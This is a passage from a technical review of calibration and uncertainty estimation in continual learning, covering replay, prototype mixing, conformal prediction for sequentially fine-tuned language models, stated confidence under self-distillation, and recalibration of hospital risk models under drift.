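DER++ made a large difference only on Atari. Accuracy there rose by three points, while average confidence fell from 78% to 45%, assuming the networks were overconfident throughout. The list of actions in Atari never changes, so the stored logits cover every output the network will need. In the class-incremental benchmarks, the logits were stored before the network had learned the later classes, which may make them less useful.

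The Split CIFAR-100 result may understate how well DER++ performs. Li and colleagues reprint published accuracies on this benchmark of 53.6% for DER++ and 38.6% for replay, but in their own main experiment DER++ did worse than replay. They confirmed that their software could reproduce the published results, so the different network or training settings probably caused the reversal. The earlier papers on DER++ described it as well calibrated without reporting precise calibration errors, but an ECE of 36.5% does not support that description.

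### Mixing images and class prototypes

Mixup, a common data augmentation method, blends two images and their labels. If a blend is 60% vascular lesion and 40% nevus, the loss is lowest when the network gives the two classes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a logit difference of only 0.4. This trains the network to have moderate confidence on images between two classes. Dang and colleagues note that mixup often improves calibration in ordinary training but can also make it worse, for instance when straight-line blends do not suit the geometry of the data.

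SAMix is a method for networks that learn with fixed class prototypes. A prototype is a target direction that developers choose before training, and the network learns to turn each image into a feature vector pointing along its class's prototype. All prototypes have length 1 and are equally far apart. For K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(K − 1), so 100 classes have prototypes about 90.6 degrees apart. Because the prototypes are fixed, training on later tasks cannot move those of earlier classes.

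SAMix blends two images in the proportions λ and 1 − λ and also creates a target for the blend. A straight-line average of two prototypes lies inside the sphere of length-1 vectors. With 100 classes and equal proportions, its length is only 0.70, while the network's feature vectors always have length 1. SAMix instead moves along the surface of the sphere:

p̃ = [sin(λΩ) / sin Ω] pᵢ + [sin((1 − λ)Ω) / sin Ω] pⱼ

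Ω is the angle between the prototypes pᵢ and pⱼ. An additional loss pulls the blend's feature vector towards p̃. Dang and colleagues draw λ from a distribution centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.07, so most blends are nearly even. After this training, they freeze the network and fit a classifier on its features, using the latest task's images and the memory.

The experiments used two prototype-based methods on CIFAR-100, divided into five tasks of 20 classes. The table gives results for the simpler method with 200 stored images, without and with SAMix. ECE and overconfidence error are averages over tasks at the end of training. Overconfidence error ignores underconfident bins.

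| Dataset | Accuracy | ECE | Overconfidence error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 66.8% → 73.3% | 15.3% → 21.9% | 10.8% → 17.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 36.7% → 47.0% | 14.0% → 9.8% | 3.5% → 1.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 11.0% → 18.4% | 25.1% → 14.6% | 11.2% → 6.9% |

On the two larger datasets, SAMix improved ECE for both methods at every memory size. On CIFAR-10, it worsened the simpler method's ECE at every size, even though accuracy rose by five to ten points. Each CIFAR-10 task has only two classes, so the blends offer little variety.

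Part of SAMix's gain comes from blending the prototypes along the sphere instead of in a straight line. In the CIFAR-100 case above, the ECE was 14.0% without blending, 11.4% with straight-line blending and 9.8% with SAMix. With 500 stored images, the two kinds of blending gave almost the same ECE, at 7.9% and 7.8%.

SAMix probably acts mostly on the newest classes, because Dang and colleagues sample each batch from the new data and the memory combined. With 10,000 new images and 200 stored ones, only about 4% of random pairs include an old image. In the same CIFAR-100 experiment, accuracy on the last task rose from 53.8% to 80.2%, which accounts for about half the gain in average accuracy.

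Dang and colleagues did not compare SAMix with temperature scaling, reasoning that post-hoc methods only adjust confidence, but users who care about confidence need that comparison. SAMix removed 30% of the calibration error on CIFAR-100. In Serra and Buettner's experiments, a single temperature fitted with a calibration buffer removed over 70%, though from a much higher starting point. The two methods could also be combined. When no images were stored, most of the error left after SAMix on CIFAR-100 was probably underconfidence, which a temperature below 1 might reduce.

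SAMix increased training time on CIFAR-100 by 14% to 28%. Developers must also know the total number of classes in advance to place the prototypes. The "memory-free" version still needs 200 extra images to train the final classifier, so a hospital that is not allowed to keep old images could not use it as tested.

### Starting from a pretrained model

Developers can also start from a network that has already learned general visual features from a large collection of images. *MT-CC* uses a vision transformer trained this way. The table shows the transformer's results with replay on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other depictions of 200 classes.

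| Measure | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 79.2% |
| ECE, no correction | 6.2% | 10.7% |
| ECE, new-task temperature scaling | 6.4% | 11.8% |
| ECE, T-CIL | 5.2% | 8.0% |
| ECE, two temperatures | 4.6% | 7.6% |

Most of the transformer's advantage in ECE over the small network trained from scratch comes from accuracy. Pretraining makes mistakes rarer but does not make the remaining ones easier to recognise. A classifier that is right 91% of the time and overconfident throughout cannot have an ECE above 9%. If both networks were overconfident throughout, the transformer's average confidence was 97.2%, which implies an error rate of 2.8%. Its actual error rate was 9.0%, more than three times as high. The small network's actual error rate was 2.7 times the rate implied by its confidence.

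Post-hoc correction also helps less here. New-task scaling slightly increased calibration error on both datasets, and the best method removed about a quarter of it on CIFAR-100. These results call for some caution because the adaptive ECE reported in the same experiment for the uncorrected transformer on CIFAR-100 is only 0.4%. Adaptive and ordinary ECE are nearly equal in the paper's other experiments, so the transformer figures may use a different formula or scale.

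Vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn from captioned images, can classify an image by comparing it with a text description of each class. Prompt tuning adapts them by learning a few additional input vectors while the rest of the model stays fixed. *M-PFT* (2026) measured CLIP's ECE on classes absent from the tuning data, averaged over ten datasets. It was 4.4% before tuning, 12.6% after tuning with the CoOp method and 9.0% after tuning with ProDA. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a similar 12.5% for CoOp and attributed it to severe overconfidence.

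Both papers tune the model once, not on a sequence of tasks. A continual learner that tunes its prompts only on the newest classes could have a similar problem with older ones, although it would have seen those classes before. Post-hoc correction again gave mixed results in *M-PFT*, where one method lowered the calibration error of a tuned model from 6.2% to 4.9% but raised it from 3.7% to 5.0% for a better calibrated one.

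Some continual learners built on CLIP use confidence to make their predictions. In *Representation Calibration and Uncertainty Guidance for Class-Incremental Learning*, Tan, Ma and colleagues (2025) train a separate small adapter for each task and keep CLIP's weights frozen. At test time, they run the image through every adapter and use the most confident output, measured by lowest entropy. "Calibration" in their title refers to aligning image features. With ten tasks, final accuracy was 82.5% on CIFAR-100 but only 54.5% on Skin40, a set of 40 skin diseases, so a hospital should not expect the accuracy that pretrained models reach on everyday photographs.

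Choosing the output with the lowest entropy is likely to make overconfidence worse, because it selects the most certain adapter. If ten adapters' confidences were drawn independently and uniformly between 0.4 and 0.8, they would average 0.6, but the highest of the ten would average 0.76. Tan and colleagues report accuracy and recall but no calibration error, so the size of this effect in their system is unknown.

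## Prediction sets and stated confidence in language models fine-tuned in sequence

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so on a multiple-choice question it can assign one to each answer. Developers often fine-tune a model on one task after another, and users need to know when to doubt its answers. Besides a single confidence score, the model can return a set of candidate answers or state its confidence in words.

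### How split conformal prediction builds a set

Split conformal prediction returns a set that contains the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the steps:

1. Hold out n labelled examples.
2. Give each example a score that is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability p. One common choice is −ln p.
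3. Sort the scores and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. Here α is the accepted error rate.
4. For a new question, return every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 200 examples and a 90% target, the position is 201 × 0.9 = 180.9, which rounds up to 181, so the threshold is the 181st smallest score. If the new question comes from the same source as the 200 examples, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined ranking. The set contains the right answer in 181 of those places, so coverage is 181/201, or just over 90%.

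This argument holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, but a poor model needs larger sets to reach the same coverage. Suppose the threshold is 1.9, which corresponds to a probability of 0.15. If the model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.70, 0.22 and 0.08, the set contains the first two.

### Why fine-tuning breaks the guarantee

Suppose later fine-tuning doubles the model's logits on this question. The probabilities become 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the old threshold now admits only the first answer. If the second answer is right, the set no longer contains it, even though the model's first choice, and therefore its accuracy, hasn't changed. The guarantee no longer applies because the threshold was computed from the old model's scores, while the new question's score comes from the current model.

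Shihab and colleagues bound the loss of coverage by a sum of two terms, one for the change in the model and one for the change in the data:

coverage loss ≤ M × L × d(θ₁, θₖ) + TV(P₁, Pₖ)

In the first term, θ₁ and θₖ are the parameters of the old and current models, d is the distance between them, and L is the most that any score can change per unit of distance. M is the highest density of scores near the threshold. If no score moves by more than 0.3, only right answers with scores within 0.3 of the threshold can drop out of their sets. If M is 0.4, these are at most 12% of all right answers, so coverage falls by at most 12 points.

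The second term is the total variation distance between the old data distribution P₁ and the new one Pₖ, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same event. It is zero when developers test an updated model on data from the same task as before, so only the change in the model matters. Such a test isolates the problem of stale corrections, which the image studies did not measure separately.

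In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) prove a more general bound for changes in the data. A stricter version depends only on how the scores change, so a shift that doesn't affect the scores does not weaken the coverage guarantee.

The model term is hard to use because Shihab and colleagues give no values for M and L. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Federated Language Models Under Bandwidth Budgets*, bound the loss after a model update in terms of training error, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. Two models close to the true probabilities cannot differ much from each other. After forgetting, however, the current model's error on old tasks is large, so a bound of this kind allows a large loss.

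### How much coverage the models lost

Shihab and colleagues fine-tuned five models from the Pythia, Llama-3 and Mistral families, ranging from 410 million to eight billion parameters. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. They trained each model on seven sequences of tasks, each task with a fixed list of possible answers. One sequence contained six language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark, and another moved from general questions to legal ones. Each task had 10,000 training, 1,000 calibration and 2,000 test examples.

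The table gives each model's average losses over the seven sequences, in percentage points. The last column shows the effect of the study's remedy, which refits a separate threshold for each task after every update.

| Model | Accuracy loss | Coverage loss, old thresholds | Coverage loss, refitted thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 8.1 | 20.7 | 1.6 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 6.1 | 17.9 | 1.4 |
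| Llama-3 1B | 5.4 | 17.6 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3 8B | 4.0 | 24.6 | 1.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.4 | 22.1 | 1.4 |
| Mean | 5.6 | 20.6 | 1.4 |

The paper reports a mean accuracy loss of 5.4 points. This uses its listed average of 7.3 for Pythia 410M, but that model's seven results average 8.1. With either average, coverage fell almost four times as much as accuracy.

The two largest models lost the least accuracy and the most coverage. On GLUE, Llama-3 8B lost 31 points of coverage but only three points of accuracy. Shihab and colleagues suggest that larger models give sharper probabilities, so a small update can move many scores across the threshold without changing the model's top prediction. Doubling the logits had a similar effect in the example above.

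Methods that protect accuracy protected coverage much less. On a sequence that mixes legal questions, subjects of rising difficulty and news topics, plain fine-tuning lowered Llama-3 8B's accuracy by 8.3 points and its coverage by 33.1 points. Experience replay with 5% of the old data reduced these losses to 1.7 and 22.8 points, and none of the nine other methods tested had a smaller coverage loss. Replay trains the model to keep answering old questions correctly, but its training objective does not keep the scores on those questions at the values they had when the threshold was fitted.

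To find out what predicts the loss of coverage, the researchers compared Pythia 1.4B's scores on each GLUE task before fine-tuning and after each round. They measured the shift by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest change in the share of scores below any cut-off. This distance explained 89% of the variation in coverage changes, while the change in accuracy explained 18%.

The 89% is less informative than it looks, because a strong relationship is partly built in. Coverage is the share of right-answer scores below one cut-off, so it can never change by more than this distance. The result also comes from one model on one sequence, and it does not show that sharper probabilities caused the shift.

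### A showcase with little accuracy to lose

The paper's main example is one run of the same model through the GLUE sequence. The first task, SST-2, is to decide whether a film review is positive or negative. In MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. After the model was trained on SST-2, its coverage on MNLI fell from 87% to 34%, while its accuracy changed by only two points.

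| Task, in training order | Possible answers | Accuracy before training | Coverage before training | Coverage after first task | Coverage after last task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2 | 80% | 89% | 90% | 89% |
| MRPC | 2 | 63% | 92% | 76% | 100% |
| CoLA | 2 | 67% | 92% | 68% | 80% |
| MNLI | 3 | 30% | 87% | 34% | 100% |
| QNLI | 2 | 39% | 87% | 64% | 98% |
| RTE | 2 | 49% | 93% | 70% | 92% |

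Accuracy on MNLI started at 30%, about chance for three answers, so it had little room to fall. The model had not yet trained on MNLI, so it had no training on that task to forget. QNLI and RTE also started at or below chance. The drop in coverage shows that a threshold fitted to the original model can fail after one unrelated update, but not that coverage fails before accuracy on tasks the model has already learned.

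High coverage on these tasks was also of little use even for the original model. On RTE, its first choice was right 49% of the time, but its sets contained the right answer 93% of the time. At least 44% of the sets must therefore have contained both possible answers, which made them uninformative. Shihab and colleagues do not report set sizes, so their results do not show how useful the sets were before or after the remedy.

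Coverage averaged 93% by the end of this run, above the 90% target, but the main results list a loss of 15 points for the same model and sequence. That figure is an average over three runs, but the paper reports a typical standard deviation between runs of only one to three points. The paper also doesn't specify whether coverage above the target counts as a loss. Even if deviations in both directions count, the average for this run is only seven points. The general finding is plausible, because there is no reason to expect a threshold to suit a model that has changed, but the size of the loss is uncertain.

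### One threshold for each task

The remedy, which Shihab and colleagues call calibration replay, uses a calibration buffer of 200 examples per task to refit thresholds instead of temperatures. The same model then scores both the stored examples and the new questions, so the original guarantee applies again.

Refitting a threshold cannot change the model's first choice, so it cannot affect accuracy. Yet one table in the paper shows the remedy reducing the accuracy loss on the mixed sequence from 8.3 to 1.9 points. Another table shows a loss of 8 points both with and without the remedy. Only the second result is consistent with the method's design.

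The researchers also compared several ways of recalibrating Llama-3 8B on the mixed sequence:

| Correction | Coverage loss (points) |
|---|---|
| None, old thresholds | 33.1 |
| One threshold, fitted on the newest task | 12.8 |
| One temperature per task | 11.4 |
| One threshold, fitted on all tasks together | 5.6 |
| One threshold per task, 200 examples each | 1.8 |
| One threshold per task, 1,000 fresh examples each | 1.1 |

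A pooled threshold guarantees coverage only on average over the mixture of tasks. It can cover 98% of questions on the new task and 82% on an equally common old one, and reach 90% overall. Angelopoulos and Bates solve the same problem for groups of people by running the procedure separately for each group, and calibration replay does this with tasks as the groups.

Separate temperatures did worse than the pooled threshold, even though they also adapt to each task. Temperature scaling maximizes the average log-likelihood, which does not ensure that 90% of correct answers score above a particular cut-off. The paper does not explain how the scaled probabilities were turned into sets, so part of the 11.4-point loss may come from that step.

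The pooled result also suggests that, when the paper counts losses, it doesn't let high coverage on some tasks offset low coverage on others. A threshold fitted on equally many examples from each task should give about 90% coverage on average across tasks, so a loss of 5.6 points would otherwise be impossible.

### How far 200 examples go

Shihab and colleagues derive a limit on the error that comes from using a small buffer. With probability at least 1 − δ, coverage with m examples differs from the target by no more than

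√( ln(2/δ) / (2m) )

For m = 200 and δ = 0.05, the limit is √(3.69/400), or 9.6 points, while the observed loss was 1.8 points. The limit is loose because it holds for every possible threshold at once. It also allows for an unlucky buffer, whereas the observed loss is an average.

The exact distribution of coverage is a better guide. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that each fixed set of held-out examples has its own coverage, which follows a beta distribution across sets. For 200 examples and a 90% target, the mean is 90.05% and the standard deviation is 2.1 points. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance as α(1 − α)/(n + 2), which also yields a standard deviation of 2.1 points. About 19 in 20 buffers of this size would give coverage between roughly 86% and 94%.

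A standard deviation of 2.1 points implies an average distance from the target of about 1.7 points. If the paper counts deviations in both directions, chance alone would produce about the observed 1.8, and a larger buffer is the main way to reduce it. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 examples, which typically keep coverage between 88% and 92%.

### When the task is unknown

A language model's developers can often use the application that sent a question to identify its task and choose the right threshold. The hospital has no similar information about which task an image belongs to.

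Angelopoulos and Bates describe a variant that compares each candidate class with its own threshold, so nobody needs to know the right class in advance. The variant would also work with one threshold per task if every class belongs to only one task. Suppose the hospital's prediction sets include dermatofibroma at a probability of 0.30 or more and vascular lesion, which the network has partly forgotten, at 0.02 or more. An image with probabilities of 0.90 for dermatofibroma and 0.06 for vascular lesion then gets a set containing both. Each task would keep its 90% coverage, but partly forgotten classes would appear in many sets, giving doctors more candidates to rule out. Shihab and colleagues did not test this version.

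Another method needs neither task labels nor held-out data. In *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training*, Cheng, Liang and Barber (2026) score each new example with the current model before training on it. To decide whether a candidate answer belongs in the prediction set, they compare it with every past example, each time using the version of the model that scored that example. They prove that coverage is at least 80% for a 90% target, however much the model changes. In a linear regression experiment, coverage was very close to the target.

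The proof requires exchangeable data, which means that the order of the examples carries no information. A sequence of different tasks violates this condition because the newest task's examples all come last. The method therefore suits continued training on one steady stream of data better than training on one task after another. It also requires every saved version of the model to score every candidate answer, which would take a lot of computation for a large language model.

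### Confidence stated in words

Prediction sets are most useful when the possible answers form a fixed list. Programming problems have no such list, so Shihab and colleagues had the model write 32 programs and checked whether the prediction set contained one that passed the tests. Refitting the thresholds reduced Llama-3 8B's coverage loss on this measure from 25 points to two, but the formal guarantee does not apply to the measure.

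A simpler option for free text is to ask the model to write a number for its confidence. Users can read this number even when they have no access to the probabilities behind the text. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, studied what happens to stated confidence under self-distillation, a training method in which one model serves as both student and teacher:

1. The student sees only the question. It writes its reasoning, an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1.
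2. The teacher is the same model, but its prompt also contains a correct solution. It computes a probability for each word of the student's text.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The third step also applies to the stated confidence. The teacher has the solution in its prompt, so it gives most of the probability to confidence values near 1, and the student learns to state such values without having the solution. After Qwen3-8B, an open language model, was trained this way on tool use (choosing and calling the right software function), its stated confidence averaged 0.999, but its accuracy was 67.6%.

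The student's confidence should instead match how often it answers the question correctly on its own. Zhang and colleagues estimate this rate by having the student answer each training question K times:

μ̂(x) = (1/K) Σₖ R(x, aₖ)

R is 1 if answer aₖ to question x is right and 0 otherwise. With K = 8 and three right answers, the target is 0.375. The researchers replace the stated confidence with this target in both the student's text and the solution shown to the teacher, then train as before. The confidence comes after the reasoning and the answer, so the change hardly affects how the model learns to answer. With eight attempts, the estimate for any one question has a standard error of up to 18 percentage points, but these errors can average out over many questions.

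To test sequential training, Qwen3-8B was trained on tool use and then on multiple-choice chemistry questions, without replay. The table gives its results on chemistry.

| Training | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9% | 0.90 | 58.7% |
| Self-distillation, chemistry only | 49.1% | 0.97 | 48.6% |
| Self-distillation, tool use then chemistry | 46.2% | 0.97 | 51.3% |
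| With success rates, chemistry only | 50.0% | 0.38 | 26.6% |
| With success rates, tool use then chemistry | 48.6% | 0.44 | 12.6% |

After both tasks, accuracy was close to that of a model trained on chemistry alone, but ordinary self-distillation left an expected calibration error of 51.3%. Training on success rates reduced the error to 12.6% without lowering accuracy.

The first experiment does not measure forgetting, although Zhang and colleagues call its result "calibration forgetting". Chemistry was the newest task, and they did not test the model on tool use again after the chemistry training. The ECE on chemistry was even higher before any training, and training on tool use first raised it by only 2.7 points compared with training on chemistry alone. Most of the overconfidence therefore came from the original model, not from learning two tasks in sequence, and distillation did not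 remove it.

Training on success rates helped less in the reverse order. When Qwen3-8B learned chemistry first and tool use second, its ECE on tool use was 35.2% with ordinary self-distillation and 25.3% with success rates. For a second model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, the two figures were 29.4% and 28.5%. Ordinary training left Olmo overconfident, while training on success rates made it underconfident, with an average confidence of 43% and an accuracy of 67.6%. Its Brier score also rose from 0.294 to 0.331. All the tool-use accuracies in this experiment match multiples of 1/68, so the test probably had only 68 questions, too few for small differences to mean much.

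Stated confidence should also be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues paired right answers with wrong ones and measured how often the right answer had the higher confidence, counting ties as failures. On chemistry after both tasks, the share was 23% with ordinary self-distillation and 66% with success rates. On tool use, with the tasks learned in reverse order, the shares for Qwen3-8B were 0% and 51%. If a model always states 0.999, a post-hoc correction could bring its ECE close to zero, but users still could not tell which answers to check. In this case, the model has to learn to state different confidence levels for different answers.

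*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) tests fine-tuned models outside their newest task, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The models state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. In one setting, standard fine-tuning raised the Brier score by 14.7 points over the original model's, and the paper's own training method raised it by 9.1. The Brier score also rises when accuracy falls, so these figures do not show how much of the increase came from less reliable confidence.

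## Recalibrating when the data drift without task boundaries

The methods described so far rely on task boundaries to determine when to refit a correction. A hospital that photographs patients every day may have no such boundaries. Its patients, cameras and diagnostic standards change gradually, even if the network stays the same, and developers may have to detect an outdated correction from the stream of new cases alone.

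### What can change

| What drifts | Example | What stays the same | Suitable correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | More photographs come from phones | The chance of each diagnosis for a given image | Refit on old examples, weighted to resemble the new inputs |
| Class frequencies | A new referral scheme brings in more rare lesions | What each kind of lesion looks like | Reweight the probabilities |
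| Link between input and label | Pathologists redefine a diagnosis | The images | Refit on newly labelled cases |

A classifier that gave the true probabilities for every image would need no correction when only the inputs change. Real classifiers are at best calibrated on average. If a network is overconfident on phone pictures and underconfident on clinic pictures, the two errors may cancel until phone pictures become more common. Weighting the old examples can fix this, but *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) points out that the weights must be known or estimated very accurately.

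A change in the relationship between inputs and labels can be impossible to detect without new labels. *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* (2026) simulates this by replaying 2,000 test images 100 times and randomly flipping labels in the second half of the stream. The classifier's outputs are the same in both halves, so the change can be detected only from the labels. Retraining a network has a similar effect on a correction that uses only logits, because it changes how an image's logits relate to its label.

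### Reweighting for new class frequencies

If class k made up a share πₖ of the old data and makes up π′ₖ of the new, Bayes' rule turns the old probability pₖ into

p′ₖ = pₖ (π′ₖ / πₖ) / Σⱼ pⱼ (π′ⱼ / πⱼ)

Suppose the skin network is calibrated for the hospital's usual patients, and a clinic for rare lesions starts to use it.

| Class | Old share | New share | Old probability | Probability × share ratio | New probability |
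|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevus | 80% | 40% | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Vascular lesion | 15% | 30% | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Dermatofibroma | 5% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

The prediction changes from nevus to dermatofibroma, although the image is the same. The formula adds ln(π′ₖ / πₖ) to each class's logit, the same kind of adjustment that removes the offset towards new classes.

The clinic can estimate the new shares without labels. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) describes a procedure that Saerens and colleagues proposed in 2002. The procedure starts from the old shares, reweights the probabilities of all new images, takes their averages as the next estimate, and repeats. Suppose a rare class made up 10% of the old data and now makes up 40%. The classifier gives it a probability of 0.55 on a quarter of the new images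 and 0.05 on the rest. The average, 17.5%, becomes the first estimate. The next two are 24% and 29%, and the estimates eventually settle at 40%.

This requires good probabilities for every class, not only the predicted one. The same paper found that after temperature scaling on CIFAR-10, the average predictions still differed systematically from the true class proportions. Its remedy, bias-corrected temperature scaling, adds a fitted offset bₖ to each scaled logit, giving zₖ/T + bₖ. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) extends the method of estimating class proportions to streams, updating the estimates as unlabelled cases arrive.

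Forgetting can make all these estimates wrong. If a network confidently labels old vascular lesions as dermatofibromas, the procedure will count them as dermatofibromas and shift even more probability to that class.

### Refitting on a sliding window

The simplest way to use new labels is to refit the correction regularly on the W most recent labelled cases. A short window gives noisy estimates, and a long one lags behind the current data.

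Suppose accuracy is around 0.80 and falls by one percentage point every 100 cases. As in the two-task example, the fit sets confidence equal to accuracy on the fitting data, so the noise is √(0.8 × 0.2 / W). The window's average accuracy is roughly the accuracy at its midpoint, W/2 cases ago, so the lag is about W/200 percentage points. The last column is the square root of the sum of the squared noise and squared lag.

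| Window | Noise (points) | Lag (points) | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cases | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| 300 cases | 2.3 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 cases | 1.3 | 5.0 | 5.2 |

The best window here holds about 320 cases. If accuracy fell ten times more slowly, it would hold about 1,500. The hospital rarely knows the speed of drift in advance, and the speed can change.

*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes models that predicted whether COVID-19 patients in New York would survive 28 days. The system used a window of 2,000 patients, moved forward 500 at a time, and updated a model only when its miscalibration exceeded a threshold. The updated models stayed calibrated through successive waves of the pandemic and always outperformed the original versions.

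### Updating after every outcome

Gupta and Ramdas (2023), in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*, update the correction after each case instead. Platt scaling is a correction for yes-or-no predictions:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(az + b)))

Here z is the logit of the original probability, ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)). With b = 0 and a = 1/T, this is temperature scaling for two classes. The hospital could use it to recalibrate the probability that the network's top answer is right.

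After each outcome y (1 for yes, 0 for no), the method adjusts a and b to reduce the negative log-likelihood, whose slopes with respect to a and b are (p − y)z and p − y. Suppose a = 1, b = 0 and z = 4, so confidence is 0.982, and the answer is wrong. A plain gradient step of size 0.05 lowers a to 0.80 and b to −0.05, so the next prediction with z = 4 has confidence 0.959. A right answer would have left confidence almost unchanged. Gupta and Ramdas use a step that also accounts for the sizes of earlier slopes.

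In one simulation, a classifier was trained on the first 1,000 points of a stream, and the inputs drifted over the next 5,000. While the classifier still worked well, online Platt scaling barely changed its predictions. By the end, the classifier's predictions were the opposite of the truth, and the method had learned a negative slope *a*, which reversed them.

They prove that the method's total loss exceeds that of the best fixed a and b, chosen in hindsight, by an amount that grows only with the logarithm of the number of cases. This holds for any stream, but it doesn't guarantee calibration, because even the best fixed pair may fit badly if the right correction changes from month to month.

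**Calibeating** adds a second correction based on how the method's past forecasts turned out. It sorts those forecasts into bins and replaces each new forecast with the share of earlier cases in its bin that were "yes". If forecasts between 0.7 and 0.8 came true 85% of the time, the next forecast in that bin becomes 0.85. This version had the lowest calibration error in all the main experiments, including four public datasets that the researchers had sorted to create drift. But each bin averages over its whole history, so it adapts slowly to sudden changes. If 85% of a bin's first 1,000 outcomes were "yes" and the rate then dropped to 50%, the forecast would fall only to 0.82 over the next 100 cases.

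Another version chooses randomly between neighbouring forecasts, and its calibration is guaranteed even if an adversary picks the outcomes. With ten bins and T cases, its expected calibration error is at most 0.05 + 20/√T. This bound falls to 0.10 only after 160,000 cases, so it offers little assurance to a single hospital.

Updating Platt scaling after every case may bring little benefit when drift is mild. Periodic refitting did almost as well on the real datasets, but much worse under the synthetic drift. This baseline is called "windowed" but refits on all past cases, so a true sliding window might have done better.

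### Adaptive conformal inference

Prediction sets can also adapt to a stream. Gibbs and Candès replace the fixed error rate α of split conformal prediction with a working error rate αₜ, which changes after every case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

The term errₜ is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 if it contained it, and γ is the step size. With a 10% target and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.009 and a hit raises it by 0.001. If the rate starts at 0.10 and the hospital has 1,000 held-out scores, the threshold is the 900th smallest. A miss lowers the rate to 0.091 and moves the threshold up to the 909th score, which makes the next sets larger. It then takes nine hits to return the rate to 0.10.

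The proof that coverage comes out right is short. Once αₜ falls below zero, the set contains every possible answer, so it can't miss and the rate rises again. Above 1, the set is empty and always misses, so the rate falls. The working rate therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, which limits how far misses can run ahead of the target or behind it. For a starting rate α₁ and T cases,

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

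In the example, the bound is 9.1 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 0.9 after 10,000. It requires no assumptions about the data or the model, so it would also hold if the hospital retrained the network partway through.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock volatility with γ = 0.005. They show results for four stocks, which they picked from 12 because the fixed method clearly failed on them. For Fannie Mae, the fixed method's coverage fell during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method's stayed within the range expected from chance.

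As with a pooled threshold, the guarantee applies only to average coverage, so coverage of a rare class can be far below the target. A method could even meet a 90% target by returning every possible answer nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time.

An old task that returns after a long absence is also unprotected. Suppose the working rate has risen to 0.20 on recent, easier cases, but the old task needs 0.05. Lowering the rate by 0.15 takes 15 misses more than the 10% target allows at γ = 0.01, or 30 more at γ = 0.005, regardless of how quickly they occur. A larger γ shortens the adjustment but makes the sets fluctuate more when the data are stable. Separate working rates for each class would help, but the rate for a rare class would seldom be updated.

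### Calibration drift in hospital models

Drift is best documented in medical risk models, which predict an event from patient records. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models from admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003 and tested them on admissions from the next nine years. All seven increasingly overestimated the risk, although they still ranked patients about as well as before. The overestimate grew most clearly for the regression models and stayed small for the random forest and the neural network.

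*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over the period. If nothing else had changed, the reweighting formula would lower a predicted risk of 20% to 16.5%. But the links between patient characteristics and kidney injury also changed, so adjusting for the new frequency alone could not correct every model.

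The same review describes a larger error in EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery. Over the course of a study of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%.

Later work used the data to determine when to update. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) trained three models on 2013 surgery records and followed them through 2023, with 1.74 million operations in total. The system keeps a calibration curve up to date, and a drift detector signals when recent calibration errors have grown and supplies a window of recent cases for the refit. The system then uses a statistical test to select the smallest adequate update, from leaving the model alone to a flexible recalibration.

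Over ten years, the system recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. This kept overall calibration stable, but the pneumonia updates improved calibration more for men, who made up 91% of the patients, than for women. A correction fitted to the whole stream mainly benefits the largest group, just as a pooled temperature can hide errors on a small task.

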